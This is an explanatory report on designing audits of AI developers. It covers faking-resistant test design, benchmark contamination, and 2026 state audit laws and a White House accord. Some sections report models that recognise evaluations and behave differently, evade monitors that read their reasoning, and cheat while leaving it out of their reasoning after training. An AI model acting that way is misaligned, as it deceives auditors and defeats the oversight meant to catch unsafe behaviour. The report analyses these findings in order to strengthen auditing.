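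In the third experiment, the regulator had no such example. It set a limit of 0.6 on the gap between the rates at which a model gave a positive result to two groups, and providers bet on their own fairness. The betting rule kept non-compliant providers out, but it used a statistic that overstates the gap, so some compliant providers close to the limit stayed out too. With the experiment's settings, a provider with a true gap of 0.55 would average 0.62 on this statistic and stay out.

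### Auditing one version after another

Evidence about a model can accumulate over months, and the developer may want to stop testing when the results look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design rewards that deter unacceptable developers whatever stopping rule they use. The auditor keeps a running measure of the evidence that starts at 1 and, for an unacceptable developer, averages at most 1 whenever the developer stops. The chance that this developer's measure ever reaches a is then at most 1/a. The auditor could charge an entry fee of C, then pay 5C when the measure first reaches 10 and another 50C when it first reaches 100. An unacceptable developer can expect at most 0.5C from each payment, so it cannot profit on average, however long it continues. This guarantee requires the auditor to count every result, including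 the bad ones.

This works for a fixed type. When the developer releases a new version, the old evidence may no longer apply, and each new audit brings another chance of a wrongful approval. deVadoss compares three ways to limit these errors. One halves the permitted error rate at every audit, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Another allows 5% at each audit. The third, called *α-investing*, starts with a total error allowance, uses part of it on each audit and regains some with each approval.

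deVadoss simulated 5,000 sequences of 24 audits with 400 trials each. On average, 70% of versions were acceptable and failed 2% of the time. The rest failed exactly 5% of the time, just enough to be unacceptable. All the data are synthetic, and no language model or real system was involved.

| Error budget | Acceptable versions approved | Sequences with a wrongful approval | Wrongful approvals as a share of all approvals (approximate) |
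|---|---|---|---|
| Halve it each time | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Allow 5% each time | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| α-investing | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

Halving avoids almost all wrongful approvals but soon becomes unworkable. At the fifteenth audit, it approves only about 1% of acceptable versions, because three failures in 400 trials are by then enough for rejection, and an acceptable version averages eight failures.

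deVadoss treats the choice between these methods as a policy judgment, but notes that allowing 5% each time guarantees nothing across audits. Even so, in this simulation the simple 5% rule did better than α-investing on all three measures. The advantage of α-investing is that it limits the share of approvals that are wrongful, even if most versions are bad. If only 5% of new versions were acceptable, the simple rule would approve almost all of those and up to 5% of the others, so about half of its approvals could be wrongful. An auditor that doesn't know how common bad versions are has a reason to accept slightly worse results in good times in return for that protection.

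## What if the developer can change its pass rate?

In the running example, a developer with middling safeguards passes the expert attack (Test A) half the time, however it prepares. Real developers can raise their pass rate by preparing. If a developer finds and fixes the weaknesses the attack would expose, its safeguards have improved and the audit should reward it. But if it only trains its model to refuse the particular prompts the attackers use, its score improves while its safeguards are no stronger against other prompts.

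In Ball and Kattwinkel's terms, the first developer has changed its type from M to S, so the table of pass rates still applies to it. The second is still type M, but it passes more often than the table's rate for that type.

Cheap faking also gives developers less reason to improve their safeguards. Suppose approval is worth V and failing costs V. A strong developer then gains 0.8V on average by claiming S, and a middling one gains nothing. If faking is impossible, a middling developer will improve its safeguards at any cost up to 0.8V. Now suppose it could spend 0.1V on training for the test and raise its chance of passing to 80%. It would gain 0.5V on average from faking, so it would improve its safeguards only if that cost less than 0.3V.

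### Raising the pass mark

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) works out the best test for an auditor that cannot prevent faking. Its main example is car makers cheating on emissions tests.

In this model, approving a developer of quality s is worth s to the auditor, who therefore wants to approve *compliant* developers, those with a quality of at least 0. Approval is worth 1 to every developer. The auditor first announces a test. The developer can then secretly make its quality s look like t, at a cost of γc(t|s), where c rises with the distance between s and t, and γ scales the cost of all faking. The test measures t, and the auditor then decides whether to approve the developer.

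In the paper's numerical illustration, quality is spread evenly between −3 and 2, and the cost of faking an improvement of d is γd/(1 + d). Suppose γ is 2 and the auditor sets the pass mark at 0, the minimum quality it wants. A developer at −0.5 can fake its way to the mark at a cost of 0.67, so it does, as does every other developer between −1 and 0. As a result, 60% of all developers pass, and a third of those are non-compliant.

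Now suppose the auditor raises the pass mark to 1. A developer at 0 has to spend exactly 1 on faking to reach it, which is what approval is worth, so it breaks even. Developers below 0 would have to spend more than that, so they give up. Compliant developers between 0 and 1 fake their way to the mark and pass. The auditor therefore approves exactly the developers it wanted to, even though half of them cheated. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification*. But the compliant developers below the mark spend an average of 61% of the value of approval on faking.

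No rule that gives developers no reason to fake their quality can do as well. Such a rule would have to approve developers that show a quality of 0, and a developer whose true quality is −0.1 could fake that at a cost of 0.18, compared with 1.05 to reach a mark of 1. The revelation principle, which let the auditor consider only truthful rules, therefore fails in this model.

When faking is cheaper, the auditor cannot sort developers perfectly. The table shows the best it can do.

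| Cost of faking (γ) | Pass mark | Compliant developers approved | Developers just below 0 approved | Developers at −1 approved | Auditor's gain, compared with knowing every developer's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% | 2.5% | 98% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% | 5% | 77% |

When γ is 1.3, the auditor sets the mark at 2, the highest possible quality. A developer whose quality is just below 0 can still reach the mark by faking, which takes 0.87 and leaves a gain of 0.13. The auditor removes this incentive by approving such developers 13% of the time when they don't fake. Offering a restricted release to developers that admit their safeguards are middling works the same way.

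If faking has no cost, the auditor learns nothing from the test. When γ is 1, even the worst developer could fake its way to the mark at a cost of 0.83. If reaching the mark guaranteed approval, the auditor would have to give every developer some chance of approval. The auditor does better by approving only 80% of the developers that reach the mark, because developers below −2 then have no reason to fake and the auditor can refuse them all.

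### When the auditor can see the faking

If the auditor can see how much a developer fakes, and can commit to refusing any developer that does, nobody fakes and the test measures true quality. But customers and investors who read an audit report have made no such commitment, and they will use whatever seems worth using on average. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that a test with more than two grades can still deter faking without that commitment.

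Suppose a company has 100 AI systems, of which 30 are safe and 70 are unsafe. A customer gains 1 by using a safe system and loses 1 by using an unsafe one. The company can disguise unsafe systems for free, and the customer learns how many it disguised but not which. With a pass-fail test, the company disguises 30 unsafe systems. Sixty systems then pass and half of them are safe, so the customer is just willing to use them but gains nothing on average.

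Now add a middle grade:

- Of the 30 safe systems, 20 get the top grade and ten get the middle grade, at random.
- Of the 70 unsafe systems, ten get the middle grade and 60 get the bottom grade, at random.

If the company disguises nothing, half of the systems with the middle grade are safe. The customer is only just willing to use them, so it uses 40 systems in all. If the company disguises even one unsafe system, the systems with the middle grade are no longer worth using, and the customer stops using them. The company's best response is then to disguise 30, which gives 40 systems the top grade, half of them safe. This is no better for the company than disguising nothing, so it has no reason to disguise any. The customer gains 20, compared with 30 if it could tell which systems were safe. The best possible test, which uses a continuous scale, would raise the customer's gain to about 23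 by Perez-Richet and Skreta's formula.

They suggest that a testing agency could publish the amount of faking it detects along with each result, or lower the result accordingly. Their model assumes perfect detection, but they expect the idea to work with imperfect detection too.

### What happens to the fixed table

In Ball and Kattwinkel's model, a developer can lower its pass rate without effort but can never raise it, and the ranking of tests holds whatever developers stand to gain or lose. If developers can also raise their pass rates with effort, the ranking depends on those stakes. Suppose training for Test A would raise middling developers' pass rate from 50% to 80%. They would then fail Test A only twice as often as strong developers, while failing the benchmark (Test B) four times as often. Test A could no longer replace Test B for claims of strong safeguards. But if approval were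 worth too little to justify the training, Test A would still be the better test.

An auditor can still apply the theory by using the pass rates of developers that have already trained for the test as hard as they can. For example, it could build reference models with weak safeguards and train them to pass. It might then find that no available test separates the types of developer.

Raising the pass mark is a doubtful remedy for AI, because it works only if faking a pass takes more effort for developers with worse models. That seems plausible when a developer has to patch its model against one attack after another, but much less so when it has the test answers. Training on leaked answers takes about the same effort whether the model is just below the standard or far below it, so a higher mark would deter both kinds of developer or neither.

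Perez-Richet and Skreta also assume that everyone knows how costly faking is. They contrast this with work by Frankel and Kartik, in which each agent privately knows how good it is at gaming the test, so a high score may reflect only that skill.

### Training on the test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which must pass tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and AI developers widely reported their scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company has stopped reporting scores on it and recommends that other developers stop too.

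One reason is that the projects are public and many developers train on them. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only that problem's identification number.

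The other reason is that many of the hidden tests are faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59% of them. One problem required a specific function name that wasn't in the description. However skilled a model is, it will probably fail such a problem unless it has seen the original fix, so the result depends more on its training data than on its ability.

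The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that had seen none of the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those 31 are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month rise. OpenAI does not estimate how much of the rise came from seeing the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

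A developer can raise its pass rate without being dishonest. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, only faking takes effort. With a public benchmark, honesty can take more effort than faking, because the developer has to keep the problems out of its training data.

### Recognising the test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

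*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* gives an example of how much this matters. A company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant that is equally likely to be well-meaning or malicious. If a malicious assistant would plant a security flaw in 1% of tasks, whether or not it is being tested, and the company always catches it, a clean record reduces the chance that the assistant is malicious to less than 1 in 20,000. If a malicious assistant can always recognise a test and behaves well during it, a clean record leaves that chance at 50%.

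Partial recognition is almost as bad, because only those of the 1,000 tests that the assistant mistakes for real work provide evidence about whether it is malicious. Suppose a malicious assistant recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those. A clean record then reduces the chance that it is malicious only to about 27%. If it recognises 99% of them, the chance is still about 48%.

Models' ability to recognise tests also makes improvement hard to interpret. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, tested 11 models on more than 1,000 scenarios designed to tempt them into deception, cheating and similar behaviour. The rate of risky behaviour ranged from about 14% to 73%, and was much lower in newer generations of models. The models may have improved, but Kumarage and colleagues suggest they may also have become better at recognising tests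 and adapting to them. The prompts never used words such as "test" or "benchmark", but a model could still have noticed that a scenario was artificial.

### Learning not to mention shortcuts

Google accidentally changed what a test measured during a small training run that was not part of any released model. The run applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes what happened:

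| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to cheating in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An auditor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by about a quarter. Even an auditor that read the reasoning perfectly would have missed more than one case in three, up from one in nine. Together, the last two rows suggest that cheating that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

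This was only one small run, and features associated with cheating are an imperfect measure of it. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google was not trying to fool anyone, so even an honest developer can give an auditor a misleading result. Fines would not have prevented it. The auditor would have needed to know how the developer trained the model, and to check the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

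### Private tests and fresh tasks

Keeping test questions private makes faking harder. If a developer cannot get any of the questions, its pass rate again depends only on its type, as Ball and Kattwinkel assume.

OpenAI recommends privately written tests, which prevent a model from picking up the answers on the internet, and says it will invest in them. But OpenAI would know the questions in any test it wrote, so an auditor checking the company's claims would need questions of its own.

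Private questions also become less reliable with reuse. Unless the auditor controls the computers that run the model, the developer can record the questions when the model answers them. A model that could solve 70% of the questions without having seen them will score about 80% if its developer has trained it on the answers to a third of them. Training on similar questions can also raise the score, even if no questions leak.

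Secrecy also makes a test's errors harder to find. In OpenAI's review of 138 SWE-bench problems, at least six engineers checked each problem, even though the set had already been through one round of expert checking. If a private test wrongly fails a developer, the developer cannot easily show that the question was flawed.

Fresh tasks avoid leaks, at least at first. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test based on known security flaws. Because models may have seen public benchmarks in training, OpenAI also built a test from recently disclosed flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised.

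The auditor can also use fresh tasks to estimate how much the developer faked its results on the old ones. If a model scores 80% on a public test and 70% on new questions of the same difficulty, it has probably learned the answers to about a third of the public questions. The auditor can then discount the public score, much as Perez-Richet and Skreta propose.

But an auditor seldom knows whether two sets of questions are equally difficult, or how often each type of developer would pass a new test. Trying the test first on models of known type could help estimate those pass rates, but it would give the questions more chances to leak. So although fresh tests make pass rates harder to manipulate, they also leave the auditor less sure what those rates are. This matters less when the developer claims a failure rate on a declared mix of tasks, because the auditor can draw new tasks from the same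 mix.

### Realistic tests and checks after release

Private questions do not help if the model can detect that it is being tested, so the test has to resemble real use. If the model cannot distinguish the two, any tendency to misbehave after release will also be present during testing, when the auditor might catch it. The test result is then evidence of how the model will behave after release.

Training for the test is also less harmful when the test is realistic. If the tasks are a broad sample of what users ask for, the easiest way to prepare may be to make the model better at those tasks, which is what the audit should reward.

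The OpenAI report on GPT-6 Astra describes forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. This traffic is realistic, but a company's own staff probably make few serious attempts to misuse its models, so the traffic is a better guide to how a model behaves with ordinary users than to how well its safeguards resist attack. Realism may also be hard to maintain. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* compares the problem to computer viruses written to detect the decoy machines that antivirus companies set up. As the companies improve their decoys, virus writers find new ways to detect them. The coding assistant example shows that a test is far from good enough if the model recognises it nine times out of ten.

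Checks after release avoid the problem of realism by looking at actual use. They also give a developer that faked its result more to lose. Suppose again that training raises a middling developer's chance of passing Test A to 80%. Without later checks, the loss for failing the test would have to be 4V to deter the developer, ignoring the cost of the training. Now suppose the loss for failing is only V, but the auditor has a 50% chance of discovering after release that a middling developer's safeguards are weaker than it claimed. A further loss of 1.5V on discovery is then enough to deter it. If the auditor wrongly accuses 5% of approved strong developers, strong developers still gain about 0.73V on average by claiming S, so they will continue to apply.

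This calculation counts only the developer's gains and losses, not the harm users may suffer before the auditor finds the problem. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall them. Checks after release are therefore a poor substitute for testing before release when a single failure could be catastrophic.

The checks also have to continue. In another case from the same paper, HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but started rejecting them after a firmware update. HP had programmed the change to take effect several months after the update, which made it harder to detect. An auditor that checked an AI model only in its first month of use could miss a similar change.

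## Will the auditor follow the rule, and what do the audit rules of 2026 provide?

The theory assumes that an auditor announces a rule and keeps to it, even when the results make it want to deviate, but a real auditor or regulator may not. How much this matters depends on the kind of evidence, and it matters a good deal for tests that honest developers sometimes fail.

### When the auditor has to keep its word

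In *A Study in the Pragmatics of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) study a speaker who wants a request granted and can show the listener certain facts. Showing a fact takes no money or effort, and the speaker cannot show anything false. They prove that the listener would want to follow its best rule even without committing to it in advance.

Suppose that among 100 developers with two safeguards each, both safeguards work in 40, only the first in 20, only the second in 20, and neither in 20. Each developer can demonstrate only one safeguard, and the auditor wants to approve only developers whose safeguards both work. Its best rule is to approve any developer that demonstrates the first safeguard and refuse the rest. This approves all 40 developers with two working safeguards and the 20 with only the first. The auditor has no reason to break the rule and approve a developer even after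 it demonstrates a working second safeguard. Developers with two working safeguards know the rule and demonstrate the first, so one that demonstrates the second must lack a working first safeguard.

Imperfect tests are different. Suppose there are 100 strong and 100 middling developers, and a middling developer that admits it is middling gets a restricted release, worth 0.6 to it. Each developer that claims strong safeguards takes the expert attack (Test A). The auditor announces that it will approve every developer that passes and just under one in five of those that fail. A middling developer that lies would then get slightly less than 0.6 on average, so it tells the truth. The auditor wrongly refuses about eight strong developers and makes no other mistakes.

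Suppose nobody believes the announcement. If everyone were honest, the auditor would approve every developer that failed, so some middling developers start to lie. If the auditor considers both kinds of mistake equally harmful, the number who lie settles at 20 of the 100 middling developers. Ten of those fail, as do ten strong developers, so the auditor is indifferent between approving and refusing a developer that fails. It approves one in five of them. It now makes 20 mistakes, wrongly refusing eight strong developers and wrongly approving 12 middling ones. It treats failures almost the same as before, and the extra 12 mistakes arise entirely because it can't make a believable promise.

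Preusser (2022) finds that commitment also helps when evidence is costly. A simple example shows one reason. Suppose 100 strong and 200 weak developers want approval, which is worth 1 to each. A convincing safety report costs a strong developer 0.2 and a weak one 0.5, because the weak one has more to cover up. An auditor that can commit should approve just under half of the reports. Weak developers would then lose money on average by submitting, so only strong developers submit, and the auditor's only mistakes are refusing about 50 strong developers.

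But once only strong developers submit reports, the auditor will want to approve every report. If developers expect that, weak ones will submit too. In the resulting equilibrium, 100 weak developers submit reports and the auditor approves half of all reports, making 100 mistakes. It would make as many mistakes if it refused everyone without reading any reports.

The cost of checking similarly tempts the auditor to skip checks. If a check costs 1 and catching a lie saves 10, checking is worthwhile only when at least one claim in ten is false, so an auditor whose checks have made everyone honest has a reason to stop. A law that requires an audit every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, removes that choice. A law can also specify in advance what happens after a failure, so that nobody has to decide afterwards whether to be lenient.

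### An auditor that wants to be hired again

The auditor in these examples wants the right answer, but a private audit firm also wants to keep its clients. If a developer would switch auditors after an unfavorable report, the firm has a reason to be lenient even if its fee for this year's audit is fixed.

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants that had to submit environmental audits every year. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers assigned 233 of the plants at random to a new system with these features:

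- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. These visits are known as *back-checks*.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

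The experiment tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. But the conflict of interest it addressed is the same in AI, and the obvious remedy is again to stop the audited company from choosing and paying its auditor.

Some parts of the system would be harder to copy. Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, and few organisations can competently attack a frontier model's safeguards. Those that can may already work for one of the developer's competitors. The Gujarat auditors also measured quantities with legal limits, such as the concentration of particulates in a chimney, and most AI risks have no comparable limit.

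Back-checks are also harder to interpret when the test is sometimes wrong. If an auditor honestly reports that a strong developer passed Test A, a second team running the same attack will still get a failure 10% of the time. One contradictory result is therefore weak evidence, and a regulator would have to look at several. Suppose it repeats ten of an auditor's reported passes, in independent runs, and dismisses the auditor if four or more fail. It would dismiss an honest auditor whose ten developers were all strong only about 1% of the time, and an auditor who had been inventing passes for middling developers about 83% of the time. But with only a handful of frontier developers, it might take years to collect ten results unless each audit included several separate tests.

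The Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on the new state laws, offers a more optimistic comparison in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. It likens AI auditors to the big accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they sign, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. But the threat of collapse didn't prevent the Enron fraud. Reputation also helps most when whoever hires the auditor benefits from accuracy. In Gujarat, the plants hired the auditors, and a polluting plant had little to gain from an accurate report.

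### Illinois

Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to undergo outside audits. The requirement, in the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A model trained with fewer operations falls outside the Act's definition, however capable it is.

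The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But these conditions don't stop a developer from replacing an auditor it finds too strict. The Act has no equivalent of Gujarat's random assignment or central fund.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. Each developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards and protects its model weights from theft. The Act requires auditors to use "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has yet agreed what those are for frontier AI. The Act lets the auditor choose the methods and does not require any test of a model.

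In the theory's terms, the framework is the developer's claim. Publishing it before the audit gives the auditor something definite to check, but the developer decides how definite it is. An auditor could test a promise that the safeguards would withstand nine in ten expert attacks. If the developer promised only to review its safeguards before each release, an auditor could confirm that the review took place without learning whether the safeguards work. A developer may also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

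*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the California law that inspired the Illinois one, makes a case for letting developers write their own frameworks. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed. Because companies have much of the expertise, California lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. This works only if somebody can do the verifying, and the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for outside assessment.

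The Illinois Act gives the auditor fairly generous access. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may insist that the auditor work on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not specify whether "materials" include a version of the model that the auditor can train, which an auditor would need to check a claim that the model lacks some ability.

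The auditor's report must cover several topics:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material departures from the rules, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over them
- the auditor's methods and the information it reviewed
- the people who carried out the audit and any conflicts of interest they have

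Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe and justify what it removes. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some. Still, a regulator that normally sees only what the developer leaves in would find it hard to back-check the auditor.

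Illinois requires regular audits, but an unfavorable report has no automatic consequence. The state attorney general can sue a developer for failing to follow its framework, among other breaches, but the penalties are small relative to a frontier company's revenue. The Act also sets no penalty for an auditor that writes a false report.

The developer's employees provide a further check. The Act protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a violation to the state, and large developers must let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company. An employee who knew that the company had misled its auditor could therefore tell the attorney general. This protection does not cover the auditor's employees.

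Federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois audit. The Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, as long as it requires independent audits that are at least as strict. According to DLA Piper, two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act", and independent audits are among the measures under consideration.

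### California and Virginia

California has concentrated on the auditors. It passed two laws in September 2026, neither of which requires a developer to hire one.

SB 813, whose text appears on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page, requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The auditor therefore picks its own tests, but the state sees them before designating it. The agency must also convene standards working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

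A designated auditor may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. It must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its standards, its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but the law does not require it to publish the results of individual audits.

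Developers have one modest incentive to take part. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, it is relevant evidence that the system's developer underwent an audit to the state's standards, though this does not settle the case. The wording does not mention passing the audit. A developer might therefore benefit from hiring a lenient auditor, unless the court also considers the auditor's findings.

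The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering from 1 January 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can investigate the auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general. Unlike the Illinois Act, the law also protects auditors' employees who blow the whistle.

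The threat of removal works best against auditors with many clients. Suppose each client is worth the same to an audit firm, and the firm would lose one of them by reporting honestly. If it covers up for that client, it risks losing them all. A firm with six clients gains nothing on average from the cover-up if the state has at least a one-in-six chance of discovering it. For a firm with two clients, that chance must be at least one in two. Only certain discovery or a further penalty can deter a firm that depends on a single developer.

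Legislators weakened the independence rules before passing AB 1405. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final summary bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join a developer later still has a reason to please it. Auditors must also turn down work if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

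Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), directed a legislative commission to examine whether the state should create a framework for independent AI auditors and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission had to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, how well current methods evaluate safeguards, and what the framework would cost. If it recommended a framework, it also had to consider licensing the auditors. HB 797 does not specify who would hire the auditors, what they would test, or what would happen to a developer that failed.

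### The White House accord

Six companies promised the White House that they would hire external auditors: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan reports that the accord they signed in September 2026 contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December they agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. Each company is to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

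The auditor's task is "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The statement does not define this further. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January.

The pledge takes effect a year before the Illinois audits begin, and it covers several of the most important developers. But the companies will choose the auditors, and the published commitments don't specify what the auditors will test, what access they will get, whether anyone outside will see the results, or what will happen if the results are bad. Stan notes that no deadline applies to the auditors' work. Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding", so a company could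 hire an auditor by the deadline, ignore the auditor's advice and still keep this part of its promise.

### How the rules compare with the theory

The table compares the rules with what the theory and the Gujarat experiment suggest. Virginia is missing because it has not yet made any rules.

| Question | What the theory and evidence suggest | Illinois | California | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
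| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, on a schedule fixed in advance | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Promised, but voluntary |
| Who picks the auditor? | Someone other than the developer | The developer | The developer, from a state register from 2029 | The developer |
| Who pays? | A central fund, or another source the developer doesn't control | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | Not stated |
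| Who picks the tests? | The auditor, after hearing a specific claim | The auditor, but no model test is required | The auditor proposes methods when seeking designation | Not stated |
| What access does the auditor get? | Enough to run the test and bring out hidden abilities | All materials reasonably needed | Not set out | Not stated |
| What becomes public? | The claim, type of test, number of runs and verdict | The framework, a summary and a redacted report | The register, but not necessarily audit results | Not stated |
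| What follows a failure? | A consequence fixed in advance | Nothing automatic; the state may sue over some breaches | Nothing for developers; auditors can lose their status for misconduct | Not stated |
| Who checks the auditor? | Someone who repeats a random sample of its tests | Nobody in particular | The state, which can investigate misconduct | Not stated |

Illinois requires audits but does little to discipline auditors, while California can discipline auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. A developer subject to both laws could meet the Illinois requirement with an auditor designated in California, so that an auditor California can discipline would do the required audit. The developer would still choose the auditor, and neither state specifies in advance what happens after a failed audit.

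To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, wait before moving between industry and audit work, and use standard terms of engagement that make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for research into ways of paying auditors that depend less on the audited company. The Illinois Act already requires auditors to report conflicts of interest, but none of the 2026 rules includes a waiting period after the audit or an alternative source of payment.

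For the near term, they propose that frontier developers in general start at the lowest of their four levels of assurance and that the most advanced aim for the second. Audits at those levels are unlikely to uncover fraud, so they may be most useful for developers who are honestly mistaken and least useful against the liars that mechanism design is meant to deal with.

### Do companies respond to what outsiders find?

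An audit deters false claims only if a bad result leaves the developer worse off, and it protects the public only if somebody then fixes the problem. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines how often companies publicly respond to outside evaluations. It covers 1,120 separate findings about frontier models, drawn from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

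Most of these findings did not call for a response. The study identified 211 that concerned a named model or developer and described a credible hazard by the standards of the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the study found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. To count, a response had to describe a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and credit the finding.

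That definition misses fixes that companies make quietly. For example, the improved variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI supplied after SecureBio's tests would count only if OpenAI had described the change and credited SecureBio. The true response rate is therefore probably higher than 14%, but outsiders cannot tell how much higher.

A quiet fix does little more for deterrence than no fix, because customers, investors and other developers never hear about it. Requiring developers to publish a response to each serious finding would help. The Illinois Act comes close, because the auditor must describe material departures from the rules and recommend improvements, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report. But the Act doesn't require the developer to reply to the recommendations, or the auditor to check before the next annual audit whether anything has changed.

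Governments did little to make up for the companies' silence. The Belfer Center found some documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those involved binding action. It also compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended similar formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

The Center for Democracy and Technology doubts that audits will help much if the law gives them the wrong scope. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools and appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour. An audit of a frontier AI developer could be just as ineffective if it checked only whether the developer had followed its own undemanding framework.

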